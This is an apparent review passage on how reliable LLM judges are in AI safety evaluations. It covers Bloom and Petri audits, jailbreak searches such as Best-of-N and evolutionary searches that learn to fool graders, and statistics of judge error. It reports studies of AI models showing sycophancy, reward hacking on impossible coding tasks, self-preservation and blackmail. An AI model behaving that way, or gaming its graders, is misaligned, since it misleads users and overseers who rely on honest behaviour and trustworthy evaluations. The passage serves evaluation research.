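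There is some evidence that judges are particularly effective when they come from a different model family than the answering model (*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 2025, cited by Zhou and colleagues). Gupta and Joshi report that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes, so a panel of judges from several companies can still share mistakes.

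Zheng and colleagues' scores are inconclusive, because GPT models did better on questions from their own family and Claude models did worse on questions from theirs.

Self-bias is a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model or family. A judge may also accept more of its own family's answers because they are better, or miss more of that family's mistakes because those mistakes are harder to find, as with Qwen3-32B. To separate self-bias from these real differences between answers, a researcher can have two judges mark the same answers and establish by other means which ones are wrong. In this invented example, each number is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts.

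| | Wrong answers from A | Wrong answers from B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 40% | 25% |
| Judge B | 30% | 25% |

Judge A accepts 15 points more of A's wrong answers than of B's. Self-bias may explain part of that gap, but judge B also accepts 5 points more of A's, so A's mistakes may be harder to spot. The 10-point difference between the two gaps is the self-bias of the two judges combined. To find out how much belongs to each, the researcher would need a third judge unrelated to both.

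Generated items add a complication because their reference labels may also come from a related model. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of generated conversations, with a deliberate flaw in one conversation in each pair. A checking model confirmed the flaws, but it had an easier task than the judges because it was told where to look. Human auditors found faulty labels on some of the pairs that judges most often got wrong. A judge's apparent bias or mistake on a generated item may therefore be a mistake by the item's writer.

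A judge from a different family than the answering model may still be biased towards it, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. If the answering model was trained on the judge's output, the judge may favour answers that resemble the judge's own, a problem known as preference leakage. An evaluator can usually tell a model's family from its name, but can only learn which models wrote its training data if the developer discloses it.

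## LLM judges that score behaviour in generated scenarios

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. To measure it, a researcher can have one model invent a situation and play the user, a second model (the target) respond, and a judge score how sycophantic the target is in the conversation. There is no answer key to check the score against, so people have to decide whether it is right, and they may disagree.

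### How Bloom produces a score

In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, an open-source tool that automates this process in four stages. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used it to measure behaviours including delusional sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's delusion instead of grounding the conversation in reality.

1. Understanding: a model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, along with any example conversations, and writes an account of how the behaviour shows itself.
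2. Ideation: a model invents scenarios, such as a user who believes she talks to her dog by telepathy. Each scenario describes the user, the setting, the target's instructions and how the behaviour might appear.
3. Rollout: a model plays the user and any software tools while the target responds. The conversation ends when it reaches a set length or the behaviour appears.
4. Judgment: a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. It can also score other qualities, such as how unrealistic the scenario was.

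The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. The threshold turns each score into a positive or negative verdict, so if the judge gives a 6 to a conversation that deserves a 7, the verdict is a false negative.

The researcher reads some sample scenarios before the full run, but nobody has to check every one. By contrast, people reviewed all 500 generated items in *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Most of these items test whether stored facts about a user make a model sycophantic or leak into unrelated answers. The judge still makes the final decision, scoring both problems from 1 to 5 and counting 3 or more as a failure.

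### Forty labelled transcripts

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models (12 according to the appendix). Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.74–0.93 and 0.56–0.87, respectively.

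The test was probably easier than ordinary use. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying failures of these two models, and they acknowledge that this may explain why the two did best. They also chose transcripts from across the range of scores, and a judge can easily rank a 9 above a 2. In a typical set, the target rarely misbehaves, so most transcripts should score between 1 and 3, and small errors can change their order.

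There are also only three or four transcripts for each of the twelve behaviours, so a judge could be reliable on blackmail and poor on sycophancy without much effect on the overall correlation.

A rank correlation also ignores constant shifts, so a judge with a perfect correlation could score every conversation two points too low and miss all those that deserve a 7 or an 8. Gupta and colleagues therefore grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), and found that Opus 4.1 and people agreed best on the low and high groups. This comparison is more relevant to the elicitation rate than a correlation is, but the sample is small. If people had put 20 of the 40 transcripts in the high group and the judge had agreed on 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 68% to 99%.

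All 40 transcripts came from Bloom. Gupta and colleagues did not label any curated scenarios for comparison, so the study cannot show whether a judge does better or worse when a model writes the scenario.

Judges also scored the same transcripts five times, which measures how consistent their scores are but not whether they are valid. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a lot, especially on tests of self-preservation. GPT-5's scores also varied more on transcripts with higher average scores, where a change is more likely to cross the threshold of 7.

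### Models altered on purpose

Nobody knows how often an ordinary model is sycophantic, but researchers can deliberately make a model misbehave and test whether the evaluation detects it. Gupta and colleagues gave models instructions, hidden from the judge, to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery or increasing cheerfulness. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the same model without the instructions, and repeated this three times.

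Bloom clearly separated the altered model from its baseline for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the baseline model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

Even a poor judge can pass this test because the altered models are extreme. Suppose a judge catches only half of the conversations that show a behaviour and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

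| | True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altered model | 90% | 46% |
| Ordinary model A | 5% | 12% |
| Ordinary model B | 10% | 14% |

The altered model stands out, although the judge misses half of its misbehaviour. The difference between the two ordinary models shrinks to 2 points, which is too small to detect reliably with 50 conversations.

The altered models may also have been unusually easy to recognise. Gupta and colleagues used the same description of each quirk to instruct the altered model and to set up the evaluation. A model that developed the quirk in training might show it in ways the description does not cover.

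Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, altered the models instead of their instructions, by removing their tendency to refuse harmful requests. They tested their own tool, SimpleAudit, on eight Norwegian safety scenarios. With the two larger local judges, a randomly chosen run of the safe model scored as safer than a run of the altered one 89% to 100% of the time, depending on the combination of models. In their tests, Petri, an Anthropic tool described below, also passed the same checks.

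Gautam and colleagues warn that a judge can rank models correctly and still miss severe failures. Of the cases that GPT-5 rated critical or high severity, their smallest judge rated 44% as low severity or a pass. The two larger judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 did so for 4% when the researchers compared it with itself. These rates are relative to GPT-5's ratings, so they do not measure how often any judge would disagree with people.

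### Why rankings can be right when levels are wrong

Bloom comes closest to a comparison with an existing evaluation in its test of self-preference, a model's tendency to favour an option labelled as its own. Anthropic had measured this in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its published document on the model's safety. Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as the system card, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased, but the levels of bias differed.

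The levels could not have matched, because the two evaluations measure different things. The system card reports how much more often a model chooses an option when it is labelled as the model's own. Bloom reports how often the model chooses its own option. An unbiased model choosing among four equally good poems, one of them its own, will choose its own 25% of the time. If bias raises this to 30%, Bloom reports 30%, while the system card reports only the increase.

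The matching order is modest evidence for Bloom. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time. But Gupta and colleagues had given Bloom example transcripts that imitated the system card's test, so the two evaluations were not independent. The judge's task was also easy, because it mainly involved identifying which option the target chose. Scoring sycophancy requires much more interpretation.

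The models' ranking also depended on Bloom's settings. Gupta and colleagues measured its stability with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every setting gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings don't agree at all. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation and 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in almost every setting, but the other three models changed places.

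If a judge's error rates are the same for every model, its errors shrink the gaps between models' scores, as in the mathematics example at the start. The models are still ranked correctly, though their scores may be wrong.

As with answer matchers, a judge can rank models in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose one model flatters users subtly in 40% of conversations, and another flatters them openly in 30%. If the judge catches half of the subtle cases and 90% of the open ones, and wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations, it reports 23% for the first model and 30.5% for the second.

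Even shifting every score by the same amount can reverse the order when a threshold is applied. In this invented example, the judge scores every conversation one point lower than people do.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from people, 100 conversations | 40 score 7, 60 score 2 | 25 score 9, 75 score 2 |
| Elicitation rate from people | 40% | 25% |
| Elicitation rate from the judge | 0% | 25% |
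| Average score from people | 4.0 | 3.75 |
| Average score from the judge | 3.0 | 2.75 |

The judge ranks the conversations perfectly, but none of model A's conversations reach the threshold any more. The average scores still put the models in the right order. Bloom can report both the average and the threshold-based measure, and if they rank the models differently, the evaluator should read the conversations near the threshold.

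### Petri's judge

Bloom measures one chosen behaviour, while Petri, which Anthropic released two months earlier, searches for many. In Petri, a researcher writes a short instruction for each scenario, and a model called the auditor improvises the rest, playing both the user and the tools. The auditor can also go back and try a different approach. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a judge that scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user. Having the judge quote relevant passages first made it much less likely to invent details.

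Anthropic warns that Petri's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many of its scenarios do not try to elicit the behaviour being scored. Adding scenarios about deception, for example, can raise a model's deception score even if the model has not changed. Anthropic considers comparisons between models more informative.

Even those comparisons can depend on the judge. Anthropic used five models as both auditors and judges. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its ratings of the remaining targets were closer to theirs. This may be same-family bias, but the disagreement alone does not show whether GPT-5 was too lenient or the others were too strict.

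When the same judge scored each transcript twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic recommends checking the judge against a small set of transcripts that users have reviewed themselves. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses three judges from different companies, but it reports no comparison with human labels.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since integrated Bloom into Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. In the combined tool, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a model writes the scenarios and a 1–10 rubric for the behaviour, and Petri's judge applies the rubric. The check on 40 transcripts tested the original Bloom judge, so its results may not hold for this version.

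### The scenario writer and the simulated user

The models that write and act out the scenarios also affect what the judge has to detect. Gupta and colleagues had four models write questions to test for political bias. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions that called for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant, and almost all of GPT-5's were neutral. A judge can probably detect open agreement with a slanted question more easily than a neutral-sounding answer that omits one side's arguments.

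Scores also depend on which model plays the user. Gupta and colleagues had four models play the user in the same scenarios, with Opus 4.1 as the judge throughout. For the quirk of growing more cheerful, the scores of the altered and ordinary target models differed by about 6 points on average with three of the simulated users, but by only 1 point with GPT-5. The judge may have scored all these conversations correctly, since GPT-5 may have given the altered model fewer chances to show the quirk.

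A simulated user can also prompt the tested behaviour too directly. In early tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, Petri's auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities should know. A target that then contacted the authorities was following a hint, so a judge would be wrong to count this as independent action.

To make the scenarios in Petri 2.0 more realistic, Anthropic rewrote them so that opportunities to misbehave were less obvious and came later. Several targets then acted less on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some had missed or ignored the opportunity, so a low score may mean that the target never faced the choice of whether to misbehave.

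In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much Petri's scores depend on the material given to the auditor. They looked for reward hacking, in which an agent uses an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. Some auditors got no extra material, some got code from a real project, and some got transcripts of the target on a related benchmark. The same three judges scored every audit, and each value in the table is the average of about 20 audits.

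| Auditor and target | No extra material | Real code | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Most of the increase in the last column also appeared when the auditor got only a summary of the benchmark, which probably suggested ways to elicit the behaviour. The increase disappeared when the researchers used a different description of reward hacking.

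This experiment shows that the scenario's origin changes the score, because the judges and targets stayed the same. The targets probably behaved differently, but Slater and colleagues collected no human labels, so they cannot say how the judges' accuracy changed or how much of the score change was judge error.

The choice of scale also affected the conclusions. In a second set of audits, real code clearly lowered the scores for three of the four pairs on the 1–10 scale. When the same judges answered yes or no under another team's rubric, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

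Gautam and colleagues varied the target, the auditor and the judge separately. The target had the largest effect on the score, while the auditor and the judge had smaller effects of similar size. They argue that judges mostly differed in how high they scored overall, which largely cancels out when the same judge scores two targets. Changing the auditor also changed the difference between the targets' scores, so a panel of judges would not remove this effect.

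### Judging long agent transcripts

When an agent works for many steps, the evidence of a behaviour may be spread across a long log. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 200 samples of coding agents' work. LLM judges agreed well with the annotators on narrow checks, such as those on file reading and resource use, but struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, because this required tracking its actions from start to finish.

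Raw agreement with people can mislead here too. *TraceDance* (2026) builds test items automatically from records of real agent use. On 84 of them, a panel of judges agreed with human pass-or-fail ratings 81.0% of the time, less than the 83.3% a grader would get by failing everything. Corrected for chance, the panel's agreement with people was 0.40, compared with 0.31 between the two human annotators. The panel was also more lenient than people, who passed fewer than half of the responses it passed.

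The review procedure can inflate agreement further. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a reviewer checked automatic labels on agent transcripts while able to see those labels, and confirmed all of a transcript's labels in one step for 67 of the 90 transcripts. Even so, agreement on whether the agent had verified its work was only 0.29 after correcting for chance.

Another approach is to plant a fault in a correct transcript and give the judge both versions. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses such pairs, so the right verdicts are known without human labels, and any flag on the clean version is a false positive. Without the clean versions, a judge that flagged every transcript would appear to catch every fault. However, planted faults may be easier or harder to notice than agents' own mistakes.

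Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, more directly compared two ways of creating scenarios. They had an auditor continue real coding sessions from their opening portion, for example by making a file read-only when the task required changing it. They also had Petri build scenarios from scratch to test the same behaviours. When a judge compared each transcript with a real one, it chose the continued session as more realistic 42% of the time and the scenario built from scratch 29% of the time.

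That comparison measures realism, not the accuracy of the judges that looked for misbehaviour. Lim and Neo checked those judges separately by hand.

Judges may also refuse to score a transcript. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 Petri transcripts, mostly ones about weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. Both were asked to rate the auditor's behaviour, but refusals can distort a target's score too. If 20 of 100 transcripts show harmful behaviour and the judge declines 14, including 10 of the harmful ones, the measured rate falls from 20% to 12% (10 of 86).

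## What searching over many variants does to a grader's errors

Some safety tests search for any way to get a model to help with a harmful request. A program sends the model many variants of the request, and a judge grades each response. If the judge flags at least one response as harmful, the request counts as a success for the search. Each extra variant also gives the judge another chance to mistakenly flag a harmless response.

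Suppose a model refuses every variant, and the judge wrongly flags each refusal with probability e. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all N refusals right with probability (1 − e)^N. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^N.

With e = 1%, this is 1% for one variant, 9.6% for 10 and 63.4% for 100, so a model that never helped would have a reported success rate of about 63% after 100 variants per request. If the evaluator instead reported the share of all responses flagged, as Bloom does for conversations, the figure would stay at 1%.

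Searching has the opposite effect on false negatives. If a model gives five harmful responses to a request and the judge catches 80% of such responses, the judge misses all five only 0.03% of the time.

The chance of real compliance also grows with the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that a model that complies 1% of the time has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 attempts. They criticise a study that reported success rates of 89% for one search method and 31% for another. The first figure came from 392 responses per request and the second from a single response, so the two would not be comparable even with a perfect judge.

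### More attempts do not make a flag more trustworthy

Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are right. For one request, if p is the share of the model's responses that are harmful and s is the judge's sensitivity, then

precision = s × p / (s × p + e × (1 − p)).

The formula for precision does not include the number of attempts. With s = 90%, e = 1% and p = 0.1%, precision is 8% whether the judge's first flag comes on attempt 3 or attempt 300.

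Across a whole benchmark, the grader's precision falls as the search goes on, because requests the model readily helps with produce a real success early, leaving those it rarely or never helps with.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the same problem in code. They had models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task, used the original tests to accept or reject them, and treated the extended tests as the truth. Among the accepted programs, those from weaker models were more often wrong. When the researchers applied a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below 10. They assumed that the extended tests reject only faulty programs, but Zhang's audit of similar tests for MBPP found that about half of the rejected programs were not wrong.

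### When the errors cluster

The formula for N variants assumes that a judge's mistakes on different variants are independent. In practice, a judge may keep misreading responses about one topic. In the table, three invented judges each wrongly flag 1% of responses on average, but their mistakes are distributed differently. The last three columns give the share of requests with at least one false positive.

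| Where the mistakes fall | 1 variant | 10 variants | 100 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of responses to every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% of responses to one request in ten | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Every response to one request in a hundred | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Clustering limits the damage to fewer requests but, as with answer matchers and test suites, repeating the test does not remove the mistakes.

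Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) report figures from a real judge in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They sent 5,694 safety prompts to Gemma 3n E4B, a small Google model. The judge flagged 0.63% of responses whether they took 5 or 150 per prompt, but the number of prompts with at least one flag rose from 84 to 290, or 5% of the prompts. If the flags had been independent, about 61% of prompts would have had at least one.

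These flags include real failures as well as the grader's mistakes, so they don't show how much the mistakes alone cluster. The researchers also repeated each prompt without changing it. Variants of a prompt would probably produce more varied responses, so the flags might cluster less.

### Searches that learn from the grader

Many searches keep the variants that score best and alter those again, instead of drawing variants at random. This favours variants that fool the grader, so the false positive rate rises during the search. The number of requests with a false positive can then exceed what the formula predicts from the starting rate.

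*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how researchers used an evolutionary search of this kind to test a model's safety. The grader began to mark safe responses as unsafe, and the search prioritized the prompts that caused this. The researchers switched to a judge that compares responses instead of scoring each one, and found it harder to fool.

Other evidence favours direct comparison for choosing among responses to one prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that a judge's scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across 5,000 prompts, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. In a test with two responses per prompt, scoring each response separately captured 21% of the possible gain over choosing at random, while comparing them directly captured 61%.

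Program searches have the same weakness. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that three of five automatic scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on one task, the 69 best-scoring programs all used the same exploit. For another task, the scorer calculated costs from data the program itself had submitted. Rerunning that scorer gave the same wrong score, so only a different check could reveal the problem.

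### Four judges on responses that another judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest human check of safety judges in such searches. The study tested four open-weight models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench. It used the requests both unaltered and as altered by four automated methods, one of which, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variants per request.

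A judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people labelled only responses it had flagged. They rated each from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. Of the 6,642 labelled responses, the researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired people to label the other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

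The labellers found 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, so about 22% were harmful. The paper's percentages, 78% harmful and 22% harmless, appear to be swapped. If the counts are right, almost four in five of the labelled flags were false positives.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half the responses for each combination of model and method were harmful. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The four judges averaged 57% according to the paper's text, or 53% according to a figure caption.

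Accuracy depended on the method, the answering model and the topic, and these effects interacted. For example, on unaltered requests, HarmBench's judge correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B but 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Overall, responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

Moving the threshold for a positive verdict would not have helped much. For Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the method. Random scoring would do so 50% of the time.

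Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm. The labellers counted a response as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its content was wrong or would not work, and they also counted partial compliance with heavy caveats. A judge built around a narrower definition would be marked wrong for applying that definition correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a judge's accuracy means little until the evaluator has defined exactly what counts as a success.

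The study also comes close to directly comparing original and altered items, because it used the same models, judges and underlying requests for both. Altering the requests did not consistently make the responses harder to judge, and for Llama-3.1-8B, responses to the unaltered requests were among the hardest. However, StrongREJECT selected the responses separately for each method, and the methods made different numbers of attempts.

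### How a judge can be 55% and 95.5% accurate

The paper contrasts its results with the high agreement between judges and people in earlier work. Both findings can be right, because the earlier tests included easy responses, such as plain refusals, and StrongREJECT had removed most of those from this paper's test set. A judge that gets all the easy responses right can have high overall agreement with people even if it often misjudges the harder ones.

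| | Easy responses | Hard responses | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Judged correctly | 900 | 55 | 955 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 55% | 95.5% |

A study that labelled only the hard responses would report 55%. The headline finding that judges do little better than a coin toss therefore applies to responses that had already triggered another judge, not to everything a model writes.

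A judge with 95.5% accuracy can still be a poor choice for a search over many variants. Suppose it grades 1,000 responses and gets all 900 easy ones right, all of which are harmless. Of the 100 hard responses, 20 are harmful and 80 are harmless, and the judge is right about 55% of each group. It then correctly flags 11 responses as harmful and wrongly flags 36. Its false positive rate is 36 of the 980 harmless responses, or 3.7%, and its precision is only 11 of 47, or 23%. At that false positive rate, a search over 100 independent variants of a request that the model always refuses would have a 98% chance of producing at least one false positive.

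Medical researchers call the underlying problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example in which 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the patients who had a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58% for the scan. If the biopsied patients are typical of others with the same scan result, the true figures are about 57% and 91%.

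That correction works because some patients with normal scans had a biopsy. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed as harmless, so there is no way to tell from the study how many harmful ones it missed, or what the other four judges' error rates would be over all responses. StrongREJECT had already wrongly flagged the harmless responses in the test, so the other judges were probably more likely than usual to flag them too.

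### Judges that agree and are wrong

An evaluator without human labels might trust a verdict if several judges agree on it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures agreement with a concordance score,

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and p is the share of judges that call the response harmful. With four judges, the score is 1 if all agree, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. For several requests, the average score was close to 1, but the judges were mostly wrong.

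The researchers also released JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. If the judges had erred independently and each had been right 55% of the time, about 660 of the 2,746 balanced responses would have qualified. One judge's accuracy was 54% overall but 17% on responses that the other three all got wrong.

Other work finds shared mistakes outside safety. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges of the same ability.

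A panel can still reduce false positives if every judge has to flag a response. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this approach at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Real failures were so rare that a 1% false positive rate was enough to hide them among false alarms. For critical cases, the company used a panel that stopped as soon as one judge passed the response, so most responses needed little more than one call.

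The benefit depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each wrongly flag 1% of refusals. If their mistakes are independent, both flag the same refusal 0.01% of the time, and the chance of at least one joint false positive over 100 variants is about 1%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. With that correlation, the two judges would both flag a refusal 0.22% of the time, and the chance over 100 variants would be about 20%, compared with 63% for one judge.

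### Correcting for precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. If a method has a reported success rate of 90% and the judge's precision on it is 20%, the corrected rate is 18%. A method with a reported rate of 60% and a judge precision of 70% would have a higher corrected rate, 42%. In one of the paper's examples, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

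This correction clearly improves on ignoring false positives, but it mixes two units. Precision is a share of responses, while the success rate is a share of requests. Suppose ten requests each have five flagged responses, and 10 of the 50 flags are correct. If each request has one correct flag, the search succeeded on all ten. If two requests have five correct flags each, it succeeded on two. Precision is 20% in both cases, so the correction gives two successes either way. It is accurate if only one flagged response counts for each request, and otherwise it can be too low.

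An evaluator can't reuse a precision figure from another model or method, because precision falls when harmful responses are rarer. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a judge's error rates can also differ between two systems even if its overall accuracy is the same.

Precision also varies between types of mutation. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers hand-checked 967 of the faults that metamorphic testing had flagged in models' answers to language tasks, and 62% were real. Problems with the altered inputs were the most common cause of false positives. A later paper from the same project, *LLMORPH* (2026), reports that the share of false positives ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the mutation and the task. Applying the 62% average to every mutation would make some corrected rates much too low and others much too high.

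Multiplying by precision can only lower a success rate, so it doesn't correct for harmful responses that the judge missed. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of responses could raise a safety judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points. A correction that uses both sensitivity and specificity would account for these misses.

### Asking for several positive verdicts

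The paper also recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If precision is 20% and the flags are independent, the chance that at least one is right rises from 20% with one flag to 67% with five and 89% with ten.

However, those figures use an average precision for every request. If a model always refuses a particular request, every flag on that request is wrong, and ten flags are no better evidence than one. A long enough search will also collect ten flags for almost any request.

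Fixing the number of variants in advance and requiring a minimum number of flags is safer. With a false positive rate of 1% and 100 independent variants, the chance of at least one false positive is 63.4%, but the chance of five or more is only 0.3%. The minimum has to increase with the number of variants, because with 1,000 variants the chance of five or more is 97%. A high minimum will also miss real but rare failures, such as a model that helps once in 100 attempts.

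If the question is only whether a model ever helps with a request, a person can read the flagged responses and stop at the first truly harmful one. This removes false positives without any correction, but it does not find harmful responses that the judge missed.

### Leaving out requests that are hard to judge

ReliableBench, the researchers' other dataset, contains the 41 of the 100 requests on which the four judges were most accurate. Their average accuracy rises to 70%, so three in ten of their verdicts on balanced data are still wrong.

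Some of that increase may be luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes how whatever scores best on a noisy measurement tends to look better than it is. The balanced data contain about 27 responses per request. If all the requests were equally hard and one judge had a true accuracy of 57% on each, its measured accuracy on its best 41 requests would average about 66% by chance alone. An average over four judges is less noisy, so chance would explain less of the actual increase. To find out how much, the researchers would need to test the judges on new labelled responses to the 41 requests.

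Removing requests also changes what the benchmark measures. Suppose a model helps with 5% of 41 blatant requests and 30% of 59 subtler ones, and the subtler ones are removed because the judges do well only on the blatant ones. The true rate at which the model helps is about 20% on the full set and 5% on the reduced one. Its developer could cut the 5% to zero without changing how the model responds to the subtler requests, where most of the harmful responses occur.

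## Measuring a grader's reliability

To correct for a grader's errors, evaluators need to estimate how often it makes them. They usually do this by having people label a sample of responses and comparing the labels with the grader's verdicts. Labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers also test graders on responses with a planted fault and use some checks that need no labels.

### Agreement with people

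Raw agreement is the share of responses on which the grader and a person give the same verdict. Some of this agreement can occur by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two raters who both use a certain label 95% of the time. They would agree on about 90.5% of responses even if each assigned labels at random at that rate.

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

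kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa depends on how many responses are truly positive as well as on the grader. The table shows a grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on two sets of 1,000 responses.

| | 50% truly positive | 5% truly positive |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 450 | 45 |
| False negatives | 50 | 5 |
| False positives | 50 | 95 |
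| True negatives | 450 | 855 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82.4% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 |

In the second set, people call 5% of the responses positive and the grader calls 14% positive, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.86, or 82.4%. Kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.43 even though the grader's error rates are the same. The lower value is somewhat informative, because only 45 of the grader's 140 positive verdicts are right. But an evaluator who saw such a drop between curated and mutated items might blame the grader when only the models' answers had changed.

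Raw agreement stayed at 90% here only because sensitivity and specificity were equal. *Beyond Consensus* reports that LLM judges recognise more than 96% of valid outputs (sensitivity) but fewer than 25% of invalid ones (specificity). A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with people on 89% of outputs if 90% of them were valid, but on only 68% if 60% were valid. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the share of valid outputs, so evaluators should report both.

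For scores on a scale, researchers often use a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the responses, so it does not show whether a grader scores everything too low.

All of these measures treat the human labels as the truth, but people make mistakes and disagree. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that agreement between the experts who rated summaries for SummEval, a widely used benchmark, had a kappa of only 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second. If 95% of the labels are right, a perfect grader will appear to be 95% accurate. This can distort a comparison between item types, because mutated items are often harder for labellers too. If labellers are right on 98% of curated items and 93% of mutated ones, a perfect grader will appear to be 5 percentage points less accurate on the mutated items.

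### How many labels to collect

To compare a grader's accuracy on two types of item, an evaluator needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labels for each type, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 430 labels for each type. A fall from 95% to 80% takes only about 72. By this standard, the 40 labelled transcripts used to check Bloom's judge could reveal only very large differences, even if half had come from curated scenarios.

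The same sample sizes apply to sensitivity and specificity, but only truly positive responses count towards the sample for sensitivity, and only truly negative ones for specificity. If 5% of responses are positive, finding 430 positives requires labelling about 8,600 randomly drawn responses.

The formula also assumes that the labels are independent. Several responses to one question are not, because a grader's errors cluster by question. If r is the correlation between errors on the same question, m responses are worth

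m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

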